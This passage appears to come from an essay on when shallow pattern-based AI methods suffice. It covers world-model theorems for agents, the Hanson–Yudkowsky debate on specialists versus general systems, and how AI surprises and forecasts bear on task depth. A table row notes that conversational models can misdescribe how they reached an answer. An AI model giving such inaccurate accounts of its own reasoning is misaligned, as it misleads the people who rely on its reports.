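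|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, perfectly | Little against a strong opponent | New positions, fixed rules | Narrow | Misjudges a fortress |
| Go | Yes | Yes, perfectly | Little against an opponent who looks for mistakes | New positions, fixed rules | Narrow | Loses rings of stones |
| Songs and pictures | No, people have to judge | No, but there are many human works | A lot | New works in familiar styles | Mostly narrow | Good details, no overall plan |
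| Driving | No, crashes are too rare | Roughly | Almost none | Routine, with rare odd events | Narrow, with hints from a general model | Enters closed lanes, passes stopped school buses |
| Conversation | No | No, but there is plenty of text | A fair amount | New sentences, mostly familiar topics | General | Misdescribes how it got an answer |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | Yes | Only on similar games | Some, since wasted moves only cost points | New rules each time | General | Gets the rules wrong, or lacks the memory to use them |
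| Mathematics | Yes, if the proof is formal | Yes, on generated problems | A lot in the search, none in the proof | From contest problems to open questions | General | Finds no proof, or one that people can't yet follow |
| Protein shapes | No, laboratories are slow | No, but there are many recorded shapes | Some | Mostly relatives of known proteins | Narrow | Ignores a ruined binding site |
| Storms | Yes, within days | No, but there are decades of records | Some | New storms, same physics | Narrow | Underestimates sudden strengthening |
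| Hypotheses in biology | No, each test is slow and costly | No | Most ideas can fail, but each failure is expensive | New questions | General, working with people | Proposes something obvious or unproven in patients |

### When shallow methods are enough

A shallow method needs a huge number of right answers to learn from, because it relies on many stored patterns instead of a few principles. Chess and Go programs can produce these answers by playing, while people had already recorded them for proteins, storms, songs and pictures. The answers also have to cover the situations the method will face, and KataGo's self-play apparently left out the ring formations that opponents later used to beat it.

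Since its patterns sometimes fail, a shallow method also needs its mistakes to do little harm or be caught in time. An odd chord does little harm to a song. Search catches mistakes in chess, and the proof checker Lean catches them in mathematics. Driving mistakes can do serious harm, and there is little to catch them in time, which helps explain why self-driving cars took longer than people expected.

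If answers can be checked quickly, a system can solve quite novel problems by trying many bad ideas for each good one. In much of biology, laboratory tests are too slow for this.

Mathematics fits this pattern worst. It has unlimited practice problems and a perfect checker, so one would expect a narrow program like AlphaProof to win, but general language models overtook it. Evidently, shallow methods can do well under these conditions but will not necessarily do best. The conditions also hold for only part of mathematics, since no checker can judge which lemmas are worth proving.

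Ten cases is a small sample, and some, such as chess and Go, are nearly the same case. It is also easier to find conditions that fit known results than to predict new results.

### When an agent must have a world model

A system could meet all these conditions without a model of the world it acts in. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain a predictive model of its environment.

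The theorem concerns a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states, where each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the whole state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and does not choose its actions at random. A goal can be a sequence of stages that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to *n* stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

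Now let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The better the agent is and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model encoded in its behaviour must be. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and goals have up to 101 stages, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value. With about a hundred times as many stages, it is within 0.75 points.

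To see how the proof works, imagine a robot and a door that sometimes sticks. You ask the robot to press a red button if the door will open at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes, and a blue button if it will open more than *k* times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. Suppose it presses blue when *k* is 50 and red when *k* is 90, and switches at around 70. Then the door must open about 70% of the time. The robot can't choose well for every *k* unless its behaviour somehow reflects how often the door opens.

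A short-sighted agent doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that has to reach each goal with its next action can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities. Roughly, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is.

The bound is also weak for rare events. With 101 stages and δ at 0.1, the model's error on an event with a probability of 0.1% could be nearly five times that probability. So an agent could be competent in this sense and still know very little about the kind of rare event that troubles driverless cars.

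### How far the theorem reaches

Real agents seldom do well on every goal, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models of the environment from the agents' behaviour, and the average error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

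Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that the original condition is too strict for a broad class of imperfect agents. If such an agent chooses its actions from the current state alone, it will fall below any fixed standard short of perfection on some sufficiently long goal. One reason is that small weaknesses multiply: an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to succeed at each stage is only about 37% as likely to get through a hundred stages. Lu and colleagues replaced the global guarantee with a local one. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, though it may be completely wrong about others.

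Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see everything, although estimates from randomised agents are less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that an agent only needs to handle either-or choices between two sequences, rather than every complicated goal.

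The theorem does not show how the agent stores its model or whether it uses the model to plan. A large enough bag of heuristics could satisfy it if together they produced the right choices. "General" here means able to pursue many goals in one environment, so an agent that can operate only one factory could count as general.

An agent that can achieve its goals in one environment may still fail if the environment changes. In a room where a lamp and a fan always come on together, an agent can achieve any goal without knowing whether the lamp turns on the fan or the fan turns on the lamp. It needs to know which if somebody unplugs one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

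The networks that gave good directions through Manhattan while having its street map wrong do not contradict the theorem, because reaching one address is a goal with a single stage, and the bound guarantees nothing when *n* is 1. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that the term "world model" covers everything from programs that generate video to models that predict the results of actions. The Othello network represented the current board, whereas a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense must predict what comes next.

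### Many separate skills, or one system?

Even if a capable agent must contain a world model, that model could belong to one general system or be spread among many specialised ones. Robin Hanson expected AI to develop as a great many separately built skills. According to *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he thought a system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and special-purpose components, which many companies would build and share through a market.

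Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this, because DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, simplified the design and got a stronger player. Hanson replied that programmers had long used simple general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was just one more. Most software still combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any AI that could do most human jobs.

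GPT-3 was a bigger problem for Hanson's view, because a single network could do a wider range of tasks than even Yudkowsky had expected. In their original debate, Yudkowsky had pointed out that people can design cars, even though their brains have regions for vision and movement but none for car design.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists what would change Hanson's mind: examples of "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improve a system's performance, and evidence of important differences in design between human and other primate brains. Language models seem to be at least partial evidence of lumpy innovation. But they also improved through years of smaller changes to their data, training and hardware, which is closer to the gradual accumulation Hanson expected.

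Yudkowsky suggested in 2017 that Hanson's side might fall back on the claim that the world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. This claim has some support in biology, where even an AI with thousands of good hypotheses has to wait for experiments to test them, but much less in mathematics, where researchers rarely need new facts about the outside world.

Eric Drexler, whose book on molecular machines Yudkowsky had in mind, pictures general AI differently, as a large collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could take on almost any task even if no single agent could. Hanson expected specialisation to make progress slow and gradual, but in Drexler's picture it need not, because AI can speed up the development of the specialists.

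### The case for specialists

Several researchers still favour specialisation, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that even people aren't general. They say that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

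This part of the dispute is mostly about what "general" means. People can learn law, carpentry and chess, so they have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, even if there are countless other tasks no person could learn.

Their argument about building AI matters more in practice. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. They add that training a system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for its capacity. With limited resources, a system that only folds proteins should therefore beat one that folds both proteins and laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained specifically for proteins.

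The theorem only weakly supports this, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to learn. Real problems often share a structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help. The argument from limited resources is better, but it assumes the specialist and the generalist have similar budgets. A company may spend billions of dollars on a model that millions of people will use for many different tasks, but nobody would spend that much on a program for olympiad geometry.

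Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that language models are unreliable over long stretches because their errors compound. If each word has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* words are all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which becomes tiny as *n* grows. But models can now notice and correct mistakes by checking their work, running programs and backtracking, so one wrong word need not ruin everything that follows.

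However, they propose building a system that can quickly learn to outdo people at any important task, rather than a set of fixed, separate programs. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. They also point out that many large models send each input through only some of their parts, so a general model may be partly a collection of specialists. Unlike Hanson's specialists, these parts develop together in one training run.

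### Where general models have overtaken specialised ones

General models have overtaken specialised ones most clearly in mathematics, where they now prove theorems much harder than the olympiad problems AlphaProof solved. They also lead on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where software written for one game was useless at another.

General models still trail specialised systems in chess, Go, protein structure prediction and storm forecasting. In chess, no language model was close to Stockfish as of April 2026. In driving, general models still play only a supporting role.

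Specialised systems tend to do better when a task requires many fast judgements about one kind of input, such as chess positions or atmospheric data. A chess engine can examine millions of positions while a language model writes a paragraph about one. General models tend to do better when people can state a problem in words or symbols and each problem needs a somewhat different approach. Even if a general model could learn to forecast storms, a small specialised one would probably do it more cheaply.

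The two can also work together. Google's Co-Scientist can use AlphaFold, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver for one of the puzzle games. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that a general model selects the service and sometimes builds it.

### Strange intelligence

This mixture of strengths makes it hard to say how intelligent a system is overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that there is no single scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments, but nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight all those goals and environments. For example, if chess counted for nearly everything, the chess engine Stockfish would rank above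 every person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. They expect even very capable systems to make mistakes that seem absurd to us. Their main example is image recognition, where a change too small for people to notice can make a program misidentify an object it had recognised. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs had learned no real concepts.

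Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one impressive success, such as a high score on an IQ test, shows much about a system's overall ability.

A single failure doesn't show that a system lacks a concept, but a series of related failures, such as KataGo's repeated losses to rings of stones, can be evidence that it does. Even then, the series isn't evidence about the system's other abilities.

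Some systems can also be compared without a single scale. If one system is better than another at nearly everything, it ranks higher under any reasonable weighting of abilities. GPT-6 Astra is more generally capable than GPT-3 in this sense, although there may be no good answer to whether it is more intelligent than a particular person.

### A threshold

Others think a system either has general intelligence or does not. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues for this view and compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, a property of computers. A Turing-complete machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory, while a machine that falls just short can't, however fast it is.

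On this view, general intelligence is a procedure for working out good heuristics in a new environment without trial and error. Suppose you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, then were given the rules and an hour to think. You would soon work out that the centre square is valuable, without playing a game. According to the essay, the language models of 2023 couldn't do this. If someone told a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it would answer 2, but only by putting a new name into a slot that training had already prepared. Perhaps models did everything this way, with more and more abstract slots.

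The author also thought that mathematics could not be a safe, narrow speciality, because inventing a new field of mathematics requires handling unfamiliar abstractions, and a system that can do that in mathematics can do it anywhere.

In an exchange below the essay, a reader objected that the comparison with computers supports the opposite conclusion. Very simple machines are Turing-complete, and nearly all later progress in computing has come from more memory and better programs. Many animals may likewise have the basic machinery for general learning, and people may have pulled ahead because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge. The reader added that logic, planning and art had once seemed to require a core of general intelligence, but engineers had found ways to do them without one. The author replied that language and culture are useful only to a mind that can already plan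 with entirely new concepts.

The results of 2026 fit poorly with the essay's account of language models. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games in a way that looks a lot like the ability the essay reserves for general intelligence. Someone who believes in a threshold could say that models have now crossed it. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026, but successive models had intermediate scores and part of the rise came from letting models keep their memory, so the rise is weaker evidence of a threshold than it may seem.

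The threshold view is hard to test because the author accepts that a weak general intelligence might look just like a very advanced collection of stored skills. The author suggests that inventing a new field of science on request would be definitive proof of general intelligence. Most people would fail that test, though von Neumann might have passed it.

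## What a surprise says about the depth of a task

If AI does something earlier than you expected, either the AI is better or the task is easier than you thought. In his October 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky warned against overlooking the second possibility. He said the things AI does surprisingly early are "precisely" those that need shallower cognition than you assumed.

He called this a sibling of an older complaint, "Anything you can do ceases to be AI", which many people now call the AI effect. The complaint is that people treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine does it, then decide that it never needed intelligence. Hofstadter included a version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and named it after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Seventeen years later, Hofstadter made this kind of remark himself when he said he had realised that chess doesn't require thought.

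But Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue's builders knew how it chose its moves, and its method was nothing like the thinking he had expected. Accusing him of moving the goalposts assumes that good chess proves intelligence whatever the method. By the same reasoning, Block's conversation machine would be intelligent too. The accusation is fairer against people who call a task shallow only because a machine can now do it, without asking how. For example, dismissing everything language models do as pattern matching is too quick, because researchers have found one choosing a rhyme before writing the line.

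Yudkowsky's remark can also become an excuse. If every success lowers your opinion of the task and none raises your opinion of AI, no success could prove you wrong. A success that comes later than expected should likewise make a task look deeper, and Yudkowsky did apply the remark this way to driving. It also helps if people make predictions beforehand. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction" about it.

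### Dividing a surprise between the task and the machine

Some arithmetic shows how much of a surprise to attribute to each explanation. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has a scale for the depth of a task.

Suppose you think a task requires a depth of 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so you are about two-thirds sure that the true figure is between 7 and 13. You think the best AI has a depth of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Both uncertainties are normally distributed and independent. The AI succeeds if its depth is at least what the task requires, so you give it about a 6% chance.

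It then succeeds, but only just, so the two depths must be equal. To estimate their shared value, you average your two original estimates, giving each a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

(10/3² + 5/1²) / (1/3² + 1/1²) = 5.5

Your estimate of the task's depth falls by 4.5 and your estimate of the AI rises by only 0.5, because you were much less sure about the task to begin with.

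If the standard deviations had been swapped, so that you were sure about the task and unsure about the AI, both estimates would have become 9.5, and you would have concluded that the AI was much deeper than you thought. So two people can see the same success and reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

How easily the AI succeeded also matters. If you learn only that it succeeded, and not by how much, your estimates become about 5.6 for the AI and 4.3 for the task.

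### Why breadth is better evidence

Suppose one system just succeeds at several tasks that you thought each required a depth of 10. The middle column of the table assumes your errors about the tasks are independent. The last column assumes half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from a single error that affects all your estimates.

| Tasks the system just manages | Estimated AI depth, independent errors | Estimated AI depth, half-shared errors |
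|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

You could easily have overestimated by a lot how much depth one task requires, but you are much less likely to have separately overestimated ten tasks by the same large amount. After ten successes, the better explanation is that the AI is deeper than you thought. This is why GPT-3's breadth was more informative than any one thing it did.

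But the successes have to come from one system. If ten separate programs each just managed one task, you would have no reason to put any of them above 5.5. The combined success of Stockfish, KataGo and WeatherNext isn't strong evidence that any of them is deep.

The last column shows how much depends on whether the errors in your estimates are independent. People may well make the same mistake about many tasks, by assuming that any method would need what theirs needs. Hofstadter did this with chess, and hurricane experts seem to have done it with storms. If an error like this affects all your estimates, you learn little more about the AI from ten successes than from one.

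Looking only at surprising successes distorts the inference further. Suppose you thought 100 tasks each required a depth of 10, with the same independent uncertainty about each, and an AI's depth is exactly 5, as you believed. By chance, about five of the tasks will require a depth of 5 or less, and the AI will do those. If you hear about these five successes but not the 95 failures, you may wrongly raise your estimate of the AI's depth to around 6.8. An AI with a depth of 7.6 would do about 21 of the tasks, so counting the failures helps you distinguish a depth of 5 from one of 7.6.

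This also makes Yudkowsky's remark reasonable. Someone who judges tasks correctly on average will still see AI do a few of them earlier than expected, and those will be the shallow ones. But that person should expect only about five such surprises in a hundred, so the same explanation can't account for twenty.

Naming the task before anyone knows the result is one way to avoid the selection problem. Mowshowitz's commentary on the Riemann hypothesis argues that this proof stands out because people had named the hypothesis more often than any other challenge as a warning sign of powerful AI. But the hypothesis is only one problem, and the long history of failed attempts shows that it is hard for people, which is weaker evidence of how hard it is for a machine.

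### What forecasters expected

Forecasts show how surprised people were by a result. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had attended the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2008, compared their odds that an AI would be able to win a gold medal there by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano also put the chance at 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

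Yudkowsky did better, but even he had not called a gold medal likely. He gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did, which earned him what Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had reached gold, Christiano would have earned much less, since his 92% for that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

Christiano also wrote down beforehand what he would learn from losing. He described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and didn't think it was much evidence about "deep facts about intelligence". Even so, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40% if he lost. Deciding in advance how much of the surprise to attribute to his intuition and how much to AI is a good safeguard against excuses.

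In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI and other risks. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
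| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

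Forecasters made their largest errors about research mathematics. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September 2026.

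These forecasts partly reflected factors other than AI's ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He assumed that a problem would count as solved only once the institute that awards the Millennium prizes had approved the solution, and that institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in print. By that standard, his 2% may turn out to be a good forecast.

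Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He also worried about misjudging how deep the problems are. They demand "intense, deep thought" from people, but according to Moravec's paradox, tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Mayland therefore tried not to let his own sense of the problems' difficulty affect his forecast too much.

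Todd made the mistake that Mayland was trying to avoid. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. He also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on problems with known answers. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

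Forecasters did much better when they had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median one-year forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill and seven points too high on a test of fixing software. They also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual revenue.

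Even so, AI soon outpaced some short-range forecasts. The research group METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

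Some people have expected too much of AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared a scenario for very rapid AI progress with what had happened. They found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this figure to about 75% in July. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were also a little too optimistic, and that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now.

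These records suggest that people underestimated AI and overestimated how much depth some of the tasks require. The same general models beat expectations in mathematics, programming and hacking, and this breadth is evidence that AI is deeper than forecasters thought. But a computer can check most answers in all three fields, so a single mistake about how far AI can get with fast checking might explain much of the surprise. The errors would then be partly shared, as in the last column of the earlier table.

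### Was the order predictable?

If people can judge how deep a task is, they should be able to predict which tasks AI will do first. Under Ngo's rule of choosing the most similar task, Go would have followed chess, but he admitted he had not been thinking much about AI before AlphaGo, so Yudkowsky could call this hindsight. Yudkowsky asked how anyone in 2014 could have guessed that Go was shallower than driving, when chess methods had failed at Go and self-driving cars had recently made sudden progress.

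In 2017 Yudkowsky admitted that he, too, would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. When Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would gain before general intelligence, he couldn't think of anything in particular. He said his view of the future gave him such knowledge only in "a rare flash of predictability".

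Yudkowsky is right that similarity was a poor guide in 2014, because people could see both the similarity and that the methods didn't carry over. But they could have used other clues. People already knew that a program can get perfect practice at Go by playing itself, while driving offers no such practice and little room for error. A program had learned to play backgammon very well through self-play in the early 1990s.

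These clues favour Go over driving, but they were less helpful for predicting dates. Even Coulom expected Go to take years longer than it did. It is also easy to pick out the relevant clues once you know the answer. Yudkowsky said that a graph of smooth progress doesn't impress him unless somebody used it at the time to predict the right abilities.

The discussion of the olympiad bet below Christiano's post includes a prediction that passes this test. A former medallist who had helped judge a similar contest said that programs could probably already solve most of the geometry problems, once someone had translated them into algebra. He expected the hardest problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, to remain too hard for programs. He estimated that a specialised AI might score 35 of the 42 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the sixth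 problem, which was in combinatorics. Christiano agreed that geometry would be easy for machines.

AI did succeed at geometry first, in January 2024. That July, DeepMind's programs failed to solve two problems, both in combinatorics. In 2025 the models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points, and both missed the sixth problem, again in combinatorics. The former medallist had imagined specialised solvers rather than general models, but he was right about which problems were shallow. He could tell because he knew the problems well and asked which ones mechanical methods could solve, rather than which ones people found hard.

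Ngo's prediction that mathematics would resemble Go also came in advance, and it was roughly right about the methods. But advance predictions still need a check for luck, because when enough people guess, some will be exactly right without any special knowledge. Mowshowitz mentions a social media post from July 2026 which predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved on 21 November, the day Lean's community certified the proof. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, would collapse the following February.

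A bet at stated odds is better evidence than a post like that. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. But this was only one bet, and Mowshowitz thinks Litt could easily have hedged it, because almost anyone else betting against a proof would have offered longer odds.

### The obstacles that fell

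In 2021 Soares used a list of earlier surprises to argue that general intelligence might be near. He recalled people saying around 2006 that it was far off because AI couldn't recognise ordinary images, play Go or the strategy game StarCraft, write simple programs, or solve Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to. By 2021 AI could do nearly all of these things. Soares thought what remained was mostly "intangibles", since people could no longer name specific things that AI would have to do first.

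Carlsmith raised several doubts. As AI improves, people have more reason to build tests of whatever it still can't do, so the list of definite obstacles depends partly on what they have chosen to test. AI also still couldn't do a huge number of the tasks people do for a living. Soares expected AI to master these at almost the same time, shortly before or after it reached general intelligence, but Carlsmith thought it might master them gradually, with short tasks coming well before long ones.

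He also asked whether anyone could recognise the remaining obstacles. Engineers understand spacecraft well enough to say how much fuel a trip to another star would need. Nobody understood intelligence that well, so people might fail to name an obstacle even if a large one remained. Carlsmith compared AI to brain emulation, or copying a brain in software, which could easily be less than half finished after fifty years of impressive neuroscience. He asked how Soares could distinguish Go and image recognition from all the tasks that AI still couldn't do.

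Soares answered that some obstacles really had been more basic than others. When programs could search a game tree but couldn't pick out the shapes in a photograph, the field was plainly not close to general intelligence. He didn't think any remaining obstacle was as clear a sign that general intelligence was far off. He added that before 2014, researchers at conferences had boldly listed things AI couldn't do, but afterwards they grew nervous about saying what it would be unable to do in a few years.

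The list is weaker evidence of depth than it looks, because different systems overcame different obstacles. AlphaGo and the networks that recognised photographs couldn't do each other's tasks. As with the ten separate programs, each success mostly shows that its task was shallower than people thought. But the list does show that training large neural networks worked on many kinds of task, so Soares was right to take it as a sign that AI would succeed at more tasks.

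Events since then support parts of both positions. ARC-AGI-3 was an obstacle when it appeared in March 2026, and several models had nearly mastered it by the end of the year, as Soares would have expected. But its designers had chosen games that AI was bad at, so the scores had to start near zero, which made the rise look more dramatic. METR's measurements favour Carlsmith's prediction that AI would manage short tasks before long ones. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but driverless cars still can't be trusted on freeways, so AI has not mastered the remaining tasks all at once.

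Soares also described adjusting his beliefs until AI progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, which left him expecting a lot of progress. This is a sensible remedy for someone who is always surprised in the same direction, but it doesn't help much with judging particular tasks. Someone who predicted too early a date for AI driving and too late a date for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be surprised equally often in each direction and still have the order wrong.
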